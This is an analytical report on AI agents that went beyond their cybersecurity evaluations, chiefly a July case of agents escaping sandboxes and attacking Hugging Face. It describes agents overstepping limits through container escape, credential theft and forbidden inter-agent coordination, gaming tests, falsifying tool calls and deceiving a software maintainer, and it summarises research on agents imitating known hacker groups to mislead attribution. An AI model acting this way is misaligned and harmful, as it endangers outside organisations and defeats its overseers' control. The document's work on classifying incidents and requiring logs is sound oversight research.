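OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which draws on practitioners' judgment as well as reported incidents. Each entry is a type of risk to an application, not a type of action. The ten include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents.

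"Rogue agents" is the closest of these to the July case, and unlike anything in ATT&CK, it can apply to an agent that departs from its purpose. But it would cover almost everything the agents did, from the first forbidden message to the theft of source code. The list helps developers decide what to protect, but an investigator distinguishing thousands of events needs narrower categories.

### The agent as insider

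*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* (2026) is designed around the agent, and treats a rogue agent as an intelligent insider who misuses access they already have. Its author has led cybersecurity at a company and has no formal training in AI safety. The matrix borrows ATT&CK's tactics and techniques. Its six tactics are Discovery, Defence Evasion, Resource Acquisition, Exfiltration, Replication and Persistence, which lead up to an agent copying itself onto computers nobody monitors.

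The author rates how far agents have got with each technique, from "full" if they have completed it to "proposed" if it is only the author's idea. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers often told the agent to use the technique they were testing. Much of the rest comes from GTG-1002's campaign, which is the only evidence for the "full" rating on stealing an organization's data. People chose the targets in that campaign, so it shows that an agent can steal data but not that one would do so without being asked.

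The July case has made some of the ratings in *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* out of date. The paper reports no evidence that models can defeat complex, layered containment, and says they have almost no success at building systems to control several hijacked machines. In that case, OpenAI's agents got through a container, the virtual machine around it and the network controls, then ran a control program on dozens of Hugging Face servers. The author expected the ratings to become outdated and recommends retesting them with every major model release.

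A bigger problem for classifying this case is that the matrix is based on the assumption that an agent actively pursues goals in conflict with its developer's, such as escaping oversight or resisting shutdown. The July agents wanted to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. The matrix includes sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does badly on a test to seem less dangerous, but it has no technique for agents that try to look better than they are, as these did.

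### The agent as a source of failure

AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) drops the assumption of bad intent. The taxonomy separates what an agent can do (capability) from what it has permission to do (authority). Its standard example is an agent that has access to a mailbox and deletes emails without permission. Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS covers this case because it involves no attacker or exploit.

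ATX-1 has 10 tactics and 29 techniques. Each tactic is a type of failure, such as acting beyond one's authority, reporting a task as finished when it is not, or passing unsafe practices to other agents. The main evidence is *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which 20 researchers documented 11 kinds of failure in live agents over two weeks. AEGIS Initiative added the tenth tactic after testing its own plugin for Claude Code. It covers cases where a safeguard inspects and approves an action but interprets its effect incorrectly.

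Observed behavior is a good basis for a taxonomy, but two weeks is a short period to draw on, and the document is not yet consistent enough to serve as a shared vocabulary. It attributes 20 techniques to the study and four to the plugin tests, but doesn't explain where the other five of the 29 came from. It also gives the ninth tactic two names. One refers to limits that a model's provider imposes without telling anyone, and the other to an agent evading oversight, so two analysts who both wrote "TA009" could mean different things. AEGIS Initiative also pairs the techniques with remedies from its own governance system, which gives it an interest in describing failures as ones its system could prevent.

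The July transcripts also conflict with part of AEGIS Initiative's explanation, that current agents cannot distinguish "I can do this" from "I should do this". Many of OpenAI's agents made that distinction in writing and carried on, so a clearer statement of what they were authorized to do might not have stopped them.

### Two events under five schemes

Two events from OpenAI's list show how much the classification schemes differ. At 16:01 on July 8, an agent wrote the first message in the rebuilt package repository. At 19:32 on July 11, agents found a private key and an access token among a Hugging Face cluster's stored secrets.

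| Scheme | First message, July 8 | Stolen key and token, July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | No suitable technique | Credential Access: Unsecured Credentials |
| ATLAS | No suitable technique | Unsecured Credentials, if Hugging Face's servers count as an AI system |
| OWASP's agentic list | Rogue Agents, or Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Rogue Agents, or Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Loss of Control Threat Matrix | No suitable technique | Discovery: Secrets and Credential Discovery |
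| ATX-1 | Authority Boundary Violation, then Cross-Agent Propagation as others copy it | Authority Boundary Violation, without a matching technique |

All five taxonomies have an entry for the theft, but they classify different aspects of it. ATT&CK, ATLAS and the Loss of Control Threat Matrix classify the act itself. The matrix puts it under Discovery and ATT&CK puts it under Credential Access, so a comparison by tactic would show a disagreement between analysts who had seen the same thing. The matrix entry also refers to secrets inside the agent's own deployment environment, but the stolen secrets were in another company's cluster. ATX-1 classifies the lack of permission, so it would assign the same tactic to an agent that deleted somebody's emails without permission.

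ATX-1's Authority Boundary Violation tactic fits the key theft better than the three techniques under it, which all involve an agent that trusts the wrong person or document. The agent that stole the key may simply have exceeded its task. One of the techniques, Implicit Authority Acceptance, suits the agents that treated assignments from the message board as instructions.

The disagreement over the message is more serious, because three of the schemes would leave it out of the record. The early messages on the board were mostly questions and requests for help, and there is no sign that the writer wanted to hijack anyone. An analyst using ATLAS might still mislabel the message as prompt injection, since agents that read the board changed what they were doing. OWASP's category for communication between agents mainly covers interference with a legitimate channel, so it would fit the impersonation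 on July 13 better than the creation of a channel that should not have existed.

### Extending ATT&CK or keeping a separate taxonomy

Security teams already use ATT&CK and their detection rules refer to its IDs, so a new entry would reach them much faster than a new taxonomy. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing tactics and describe how an agent makes decisions and links techniques together. They reported in June that Anthropic was in "active conversations with MITRE" about this. MITRE lists no contributors with an Anthropic affiliation for version 20 and does not mention the talks in its summary of the release, so it is unclear whether the talks influenced the new AI techniques. In February, MITRE (2026) also announced an independent advisory council to support ATT&CK's long-term integrity.

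MITRE judges a new technique by whether defenders would detect or block it differently, which is a good guide to what belongs in its catalog. Some signs of autonomous attacks might qualify, since hundreds of agents retrying the same step look different from one person at a keyboard. Breaking an instruction would not qualify, because a defender at Hugging Face would block a stolen credential the same way whether or not the agent's developer had forbidden the theft. Adding cheating on tests would also make the catalog less focused, since its value comes from describing adversaries.

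A separate taxonomy could start with whether the agent had permission for what it did, and could include cases in which no outside system is harmed, such as the copied software library. It could also change quickly as new behavior appears. But the existing attempts are based on little evidence from real incidents, and each uses its own terms. An investigator who used only such a taxonomy couldn't compare the agent's behavior with that of human intruders. An outside victim could hardly use it, because the victim's logs don't contain the agent's instructions.

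### Two labels for each event

The remaining option is to give every event two labels, one for the technical act and one for the breach of instructions. The first is an ATT&CK technique, or "none" if no technique applies. The second records which limit the agent crossed, who set it, and whether anyone had written it down, and it is left empty if the agent crossed no limit.

| Event | Technical act | Breach of instructions |
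|---|---|---|
| July 8: first message in the rebuilt repository | None | Contact between agents that OpenAI meant to isolate |
| July 11: stolen key and token | Unsecured Credentials | Went beyond the one weakness the task allowed agents to exploit |
| July 10 or 11: KAM1196A pressed to take down its target | None | Unauthorized coordination to manipulate the evaluation |
| July 19: flag captured with a working exploit | Whichever exploit technique fits the target | None |
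| September 2025: Claude Code extracts certificates for GTG-1002 | Unsecured Credentials | None toward the operator, but against Anthropic's usage policy |

The two credential thefts have the same technical label, which is what a defender needs. The second label shows that one agent exceeded its task while the other did what its operator wanted. A hijacked agent would get a different second label from either, because it followed an outsider's instructions. For the flag capture, the second label shows that the action was permitted.

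For the second label, investigators could start with the short list of triggers in the rules OpenAI is writing for when staff must escalate an incident. The triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls. Investigators would need to add an entry for manipulating an evaluation. Because the list describes conduct without assuming a motive, it avoids the main weakness of the Loss of Control Threat Matrix.

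Using two labels also takes more work, and nobody has tested whether analysts would agree on the second. It should be fairly easy to tell whether an agent crossed a written limit, but it is harder when the limit is unwritten. OpenAI notes that developers may want an agent to find shortcuts, so the boundary is hard to draw in training. Agents that joined the attack because of a message on the board raise a similar problem, since some may have thought they were following legitimate instructions. The label should record that they crossed the limit, and a separate note citing their reasoning should address whether they knew it.

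Autonomous orchestration still does not fit either label, because it is a property of many events together. Investigators can record it once for the whole incident, along with the evidence that no person was choosing the steps.

Even with these complications, using two labels seems best for investigators. It keeps ATT&CK's connection to detection and to older cases, and MITRE doesn't have to decide whether a model cheating on a test is an adversary. It also lets two organizations divide the work. On July 16, Hugging Face could have filled in the technical label for many events but not the second label, which it should have marked "unknown". A later reader might have taken a blank label to mean that the agents were following orders.

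## Comparing incidents by their techniques

Once investigators have labeled the events in several incidents by technique, they can compare the incidents. The labels help somewhat in judging whether two incidents are alike, such as whether both had the same kind of intruder. They are a poor measure of severity, and they can't show whether incidents are getting worse over time unless investigators also know how many runs there were, what the agents had permission to do and how good the records were.

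### Technique profiles and overlap

A technique profile is the set of techniques that an intruder used in one incident. It doesn't record the order of the techniques, how often each was used or whether it worked. Ignoring repetition is useful when the intruder is an agent, because hundreds of runs that try the same step count the same as one.

Two simple measures compare a larger profile A with a smaller profile B:

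Jaccard overlap = techniques in both A and B / techniques in A or B

Containment = techniques in both A and B / techniques in B

Suppose A has 30 techniques, B has 16, and they share 12. Together they contain 30 + 16 − 12 = 34 different techniques, so the Jaccard overlap is 12/34 = 0.35. The containment is 12/16 = 0.75.

The measures differ so much because the profiles differ in size. If all 16 techniques in B were also in A, the Jaccard overlap would be only 16/30 = 0.53, while containment would be 1. Containment is therefore better for comparing a complete intrusion with one that defenders stopped early. But it can overstate similarity when one profile is very short. If an intruder only scanned a network and guessed some passwords, their profile would be fully contained in that of almost anyone who broke in. Analysts should publish both measures with the sizes of the profiles.

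Both profiles also have to use the same version of ATT&CK and the same level of detail. MITRE replaced the ID for impairing defenses in April 2026. Two profiles of the same 16 techniques, one with the old ID and one with the new, would have an overlap of 15/17, or 0.88, instead of 1.

Even two profiles of the same campaign can differ. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for GTG-1002's espionage campaign, and Anthropic counted 30. If all of MITRE's 26 were among Anthropic's 30, the overlap would be 26/30, or 0.87, so an overlap of 0.87 between two incidents is very little evidence that their techniques differed.

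### Severity in Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest public test of whether a broad profile means a dangerous actor. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so an observation seems to be one technique in one account, however often the person used it.

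Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1, and someone with clear malicious intent (0.9) gets a lot of help from the model with malware (0.8), but there is no known victim (0). Multiplying the parts gives 0, while averaging them gives 0.57. Guru and colleagues wanted cases like this to stand out, so their score measures how worrying a case is, not how much damage it did or whether the attack would have worked.

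The number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly with this risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of its variation. GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. Technical skill was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score.

The specific techniques an actor used were more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues say it gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

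A shared rare technique is much better evidence of a connection between two accounts than a shared common one, but Jaccard overlap and containment weight both equally. Developing attack tools, mostly malware, appeared in 69% of the accounts, so two unrelated accounts would both have it about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). Lateral movement appeared in 6.5%, so two unrelated accounts would both have it about 0.4% of the time.

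The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so tracking only that number would have missed the increase.

Two problems make it hard to apply these results to agents that exceed their instructions. First, the accounts leave out people whom Anthropic never caught, or caught too early to learn much about. Second, the accounts belonged to human users, so their profiles contain only what people asked Claude to do. A person who got into a network with Claude's help may have carried on without it, which could partly explain why lateral movement makes up only 0.7% of the observations. An agent acting alone has to do every step itself, so its transcript should contain all of them.

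### Agents that imitated known groups

Analysts also compare profiles to work out who was behind an intrusion. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues tested how easily an agent could mislead these analysts. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the security industry's term for a skilled group that often works for a state. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on MITRE's pages for five such groups and set it against an AI defender, which had 30 minutes to prepare.

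Half of the 20 experiments used a simulated company network, and half used a simulated military one. The attackers took over 2 to 12 machines in each company experiment. They made almost no progress on the military network, which had much stronger internal barriers. The company experiments therefore produced the longer profiles, and Balassone and colleagues compared those with MITRE's official ones. Precision here is the share of the agent's techniques that appear in the official profile, calculated the same way as containment.

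| Group imitated | Matching techniques | Precision | Against an Opus 4.6 defender | Against a smaller defender model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 32 of 45 | 71% | 18 techniques, 6 machines | 41 techniques, 12 machines |
| APT29 (Russia) | 33 of 41 | 80% | 31 techniques, 3 machines | 16 techniques, 6 machines |
| APT41 (China) | 27 of 42 | 64% | 24 techniques, 4 machines | 33 techniques, 11 machines |
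| APT44 (Russia) | 25 of 42 | 60% | 30 techniques, 2 machines | 25 techniques, 10 machines |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | 21 of 38 | 55% | 29 techniques, 8 machines | 29 techniques, 10 machines |

The precision figures alone don't establish Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that almost anyone with access to a capable model could plausibly pass for one of these groups. They show only how well each agent matched the official profile of the group it was imitating, and an agent posing as APT29 might have matched APT28's profile nearly as well. The official profiles also included techniques that MITRE associates with a group only through its software, which makes matches easier. Across all the experiments, the agents used just 4 to 34% of the documented techniques that were possible on these networks. They left out some of the most distinctive behavior, such as custom malware and targeted phishing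 emails.

The experiments give stronger evidence of a different problem, which is that the agents resembled one another. All five personas began with the same scanning and password guessing, so an analyst who saw only the early stages could not have told them apart. In 8 of the 10 company experiments, the attacker took over the defender's management software and used it to control machines, although none of the profiles it had received included this technique.

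The table also suggests how much a single actor's profile can vary. If the totals in the second column combine both experiments for each group, as they seem to, the two APT29 runs shared only 31 + 16 − 41 = 6 techniques, a Jaccard overlap of 6/41, or 0.15. The other four pairs have overlaps between 0.31 and 0.53. Within each pair, the model, persona and network were the same, and only the defender changed. A low overlap between two real incidents is therefore weak evidence that different actors were responsible.

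As in Anthropic's data, the number of techniques is a poor guide to severity here. The APT44 imitation took over 2 machines using 30 techniques in one run, and 10 machines using 25 in another. Across all ten company experiments, the correlation between the number of techniques and the number of machines taken over is about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few cases.

Balassone and colleagues used only one attacking model and their own harness. A preliminary check on another harness reproduced only the imitations of APT28 and APT29. The attacking model also drafted the technique labels, though a person reviewed them. The "collapse" of attribution by technique in their title is an overstatement, because careful analysts also look at malware, servers and targets. But technique profiles were already the weakest of these clues, and it is now easier to plant a false trail.

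### Other agents that went beyond their tests

The Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Several more cases, at Anthropic and elsewhere, became public within three weeks of OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs, in six of which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models were looking for a flag, as in ExploitGym. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The models did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

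In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

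In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in late July. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code. After a bystander warned that the code was malware, the agent denied this and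 posted a supposedly independent review from its second account. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, the agent also sent targeted emails with malicious content. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

OpenAI disclosed two further cases on the same day as AISI, including one in which a model broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Meta then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, breached an unnamed company and altered its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The News. Irregular said in the same report that this was the fault Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved no "sophisticated cyber action". In a letter to Meta's chief executive,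 US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incident an autonomous attack. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an agent can act alone and still use simple methods. Meta said it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

The mildest case involves Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The research firm Frontier Security found that the model got around a test sandbox and reached outside information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The OECD's incident database entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

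METR began collecting cases before the summer, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR selected 18 from its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. It scores them on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection) rather than using ATT&CK. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The highest tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown.

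The cases compare as follows. The tactics come from applying ATT&CK to the published descriptions, so they are minimums and some are debatable.

| Case | Setting | Permissions | Tactics reached | Records available | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 runs | Flag-capture tests built by Irregular | Models told they had no internet; no stated limits on targets | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access, Collection, Exfiltration; Impact if deleting records counts | Transcripts, one of them public | Anthropic, with Irregular; METR agreed to follow |
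| AISI, 10 of 122 runs | Two simulated networks | Internet allowed; no explicit ban on approaching outsiders | Resource Development, Stealth; Initial Access mostly attempted | Transcripts, network alerts, activity on GitHub | AISI; METR review planned |
| Meta | Test by Irregular | Internet open by mistake; instructions unpublished | Initial Access, possibly Impact | Little public in August | Meta |
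| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Sandboxed hacking test | No outside access intended | None certain | Little public, but others can test the model | Frontier Security |
| METR's 44 incidents | METR's tests and companies' own use and tests | Varied | Not classified | Transcripts for METR's 18; often short summaries for the rest | METR, often from companies' accounts |

In separate tests by Anthropic and AISI, Mythos 5 opened accounts on a public software platform and tried to spread malicious code through it. ATT&CK would class both as supply-chain attacks, and an analyst would rightly suspect the same kind of actor. But one attack relied on automatic installation and the other on deceiving a maintainer, so METR's deception scale would separate them more clearly than the ATT&CK technique does. The agents' permissions also differed, since only AISI had intended its agents to be online.

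Another way to compare severity is to use a single scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents it discusses at Level 2 of its five-level scale for loss of control. That rating is easy to communicate, but it doesn't help anyone rank the incidents because they all share the same level.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

News reports and databases often describe all of these incidents as escapes. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) includes a machine-written summary in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all "escaped controlled testing environments". OpenAI's agents did break out, but Anthropic's and Meta's went through a connection that somebody had left open. Constantin's article lists AISI's agents among those that broke out of tests, although AISI says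 that none of them tried to leave the sandbox. The OECD's database also has a separate entry for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so anyone counting entries would count that case twice.

The cases are not independent either. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from Irregular, and Meta's incident involved the same fault. The five incidents show that the fault affected several models, but not that five separate safeguards failed.

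The larger problem is that a count depends on three things besides the agents' behavior in any one setting: how many runs there were, what the setting permitted, and how likely somebody was to notice. Roughly,

expected number of known incidents = runs × rate per run × chance of detection.

Suppose one laboratory has 100,000 runs, of which 0.01% go wrong, and it detects 90% of those, so it reports about nine incidents. A second laboratory has 1,000 runs, of which 1% go wrong, but it detects only 30% of those, so it reports about three. The first laboratory looks three times worse by number of reported incidents, although its agents misbehave a hundredth as often.

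AISI published enough data to calculate the share of runs with unsanctioned actions. Of its 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions were in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have used Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3% of Sol's. The 95% Wilson intervals are wide, about 11 to 35% for Mythos 5 and 1 to 15% for Sol. The actual uncertainty is greater because the formula assumes independent runs, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online.

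A rate also needs a sensible denominator. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. After the second search, the total was seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The rate fell because the company had added huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work, in which a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become safer. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had both a hacking task and an open connection, but Anthropic does not give that number.

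Permissions affect how often agents misbehave. Mythos 5 was responsible for one of the runs in Anthropic's first search. It misbehaved in 21% of its runs at AISI, where some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This compares the models more fairly than any count of incidents because they all faced the same situation. How well the results apply to real systems is still uncertain, since the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

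A single incident can give a misleading impression of a model for the same reason. In July, Anthropic suggested that its newer models might respond better, because the most recent of the three had stopped by itself. The company then restarted that model many times from points in the original transcript, and it carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in similar experiments, clearer evidence against this barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Results like this led Anthropic to revise its July verdict that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, although a technique profile would have been the same under either verdict.

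METR's list shows how much a count of incidents depends on what companies disclose. Of its 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes with its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share reflects how much it publishes, and possibly nothing else. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting cases, so the list isn't meant to be complete. It warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. The scores come partly from Claude Opus 4.7, which was the agent in seven of the incidents.

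In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) try to avoid depending on companies by looking for cases in public sources. They do this because behavior in artificial tests may not occur in ordinary use. Public sources widen the search, but a count of public posts will rise if more people use agents or more users post about them, even if the agents behave no differently.

The summer's cases are poor evidence of a trend for a similar reason. The events were spread over most of the year. Anthropic's earliest was in January, others were in April, and OpenAI's agents were already using other people's accounts in May. Constantin calls the disclosures of August 4 at least the fourth such case in a month, which is true only of the announcements. Anthropic's cases came to light in the summer because OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its old transcripts.

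Each organization's findings depended on its monitoring and records. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic while its evaluation was still running and stopped everything within an hour. Anthropic had no such alert, and the two affected organizations it first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic learned of the break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts and searched them, and its first search missed one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants all developers to track such incidents systematically. Until they do, developers that keep few records and never search them will appear to have the fewest incidents.

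## What AI laboratories should be required to log

Voluntary logging favors the developers that log least, and a legal minimum would remove that advantage. This year's incidents suggest what the minimum should include, because even investigators with unusually good access lacked some basic facts. Investigators at OpenAI had to estimate when each agent acted. Anthropic had no reliable list of which evaluation runs had been online. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had to scan about 481 million transcripts for traces such as web addresses, then have Claude review the 9.2 million flagged.

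### A minimum record

Each field in the table below would have supplied information missing from one of these investigations. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Field | Question it answers | Evidence of need |
|---|---|---|
| Time of every action | Which agent acted first? | Wijk and colleagues had to estimate times, and their worst test error was about nine hours |
| ID of the run and of the parent run that launched it | Which run did this, and what started it? | Agents chose their own names on the message board, and one posted under another's |
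| Exact model checkpoint and harness version | Which model and software need testing or repair? | OpenAI found another checkpoint from the internal research model's family six days after staff reported the family shut down |
| Full instructions, permissions and budget | What was the agent allowed to do? | Hugging Face could see the break-in but not the task behind it |
| Reasoning | What did the agent know and plan? | Hugging Face inferred a theft of solutions, while the transcripts pointed mainly to the scorer |
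| Tool calls, both as requested and as executed | Did the command in the transcript really run? | Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts |
| Network traffic, recorded outside the sandbox | Where did the run's connections go? | Anthropic had to look for web addresses in transcripts |
| A separate credential for each run | Which run used a shared service? | Many OpenAI runs shared one login for the package repository |
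| Messages between agents, with writers and readers | Who passed on a method or an order? | The outside investigators had no copy of the June message board |
| Resets, crashes and stops, with their causes | Why does the record have a gap? | The outside investigators could only infer why the attack's coordinators stopped together on July 12 |
| Score or reward | Did the developer's own system reward the behavior? | OpenAI found that training had rewarded some cheating |
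| Alerts, with the decision taken, the reasons and who decided | Who knew, and why did the run continue? | OpenAI has not published the reasons for letting the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert |

The fields are most useful in combination. Suppose a network monitor records a connection to an outside company at 16:07. The credential identifies the run, the run's record identifies the checkpoint and the task, and the transcript shows that the agent had just read message 812. The message record shows which other run wrote it. In the July case, investigators had to work out several of these links by matching text. Hugging Face similarly had to correlate thousands of weak signals in its own records across several systems, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

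Agents can steal each other's credentials, so a credential doesn't prove which agent used it. Investigators should check it against the network record, which shows which sandbox the connection came from. The program that records executed commands and network traffic also has to run where the agent can't access it.

### Training and evaluation runs

The minimum record should cover every run in which a model can use tools, including training and internal evaluations. Training and evaluation runs often lack the safeguards that developers build into their products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in its products. A logging rule limited to products would therefore omit the runs where logs are most needed.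 Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs.

Training records also show how a behavior developed. OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the incident. In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, the rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Records of the July evaluation alone could not have shown either trend.

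Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing of only the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. It also points out that risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo tests AI models and has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies. But the incident supports its argument, because the internal research model had no finished version for customers and so would never have been tested before release.

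### What OpenTelemetry already provides

Developers could use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats for recording what software does and has conventions for generative AI. It divides a record into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and has a start time, an end time and the ID of the span that launched it. The conventions also provide standard names for details such as the model, the agent and the tool. A span can link to spans in other records, which would be a natural way to connect an agent that reads a message to the one that wrote it.

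The conventions cover times, parent runs and tool calls fairly well. However, they make it optional to record the text of instructions and messages, which investigators need most, because it may contain private information. The model's name may not identify the exact checkpoint. If the harness writes the spans, they can also contain falsified tool calls.

OpenTelemetry also does not specify how long operators must keep records or who can delete them. Operators of busy services often save only a sample of their traces to reduce costs. Sampling works for finding slow software, but if an agent breaks into another company in one run out of 10,000, a 1% sample will probably miss it. A rule could adopt OpenTelemetry's format, require labs to record the text and forbid sampling for runs with tools. It would also need to require records from outside the harness and records of resets, rewards and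 decisions about alerts.

### What the law requires

No law discussed here clearly requires a developer to keep transcripts of its internal evaluations. The logging rule in the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to a hacking test inside a laboratory. Providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically and must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

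The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents (Article 73). According to *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), an anonymous guide from AI Investigations, the article covers what to report, to whom and when, but not how to investigate. It does give evidence some protection, because a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

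The most capable general-purpose models fall under separate rules. Their developers must evaluate them, document tests in which people try to make them misbehave, and track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detail. Signatories have five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Their reports should include an analysis of the cause, and signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. For each relevant evaluation, they also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Developers can hardly do this without keeping some transcripts, but the code does not require them to keep every transcript.

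It is unclear how far these rules cover the July evaluation. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the European Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and the code covers the whole cycle. The case for applying the rules to GPT-5.6 Sol is strong because it was already available to customers. OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model, so the law could cover the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of that model.

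California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July intrusion qualifies.

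New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, until five years after they stopped offering the model. Later amendments, which brought the act closer to California's law, appear to have removed that duty. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits may push developers to keep more records for auditors to examine, but they don't replace a rule on what to log.

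| Rule | Records developers must keep | Reports they must make | Internal evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, for at least six months | Serious incidents | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Documentation of tests and incidents | Serious incidents | Covered in part; doubtful for models never meant for the market |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Information about incidents, for at least five years | Incidents, plus samples from evaluations | Results and samples, not every transcript |
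| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Critical incidents within 15 days, plus risk summaries | Risks from internal use, not transcripts |
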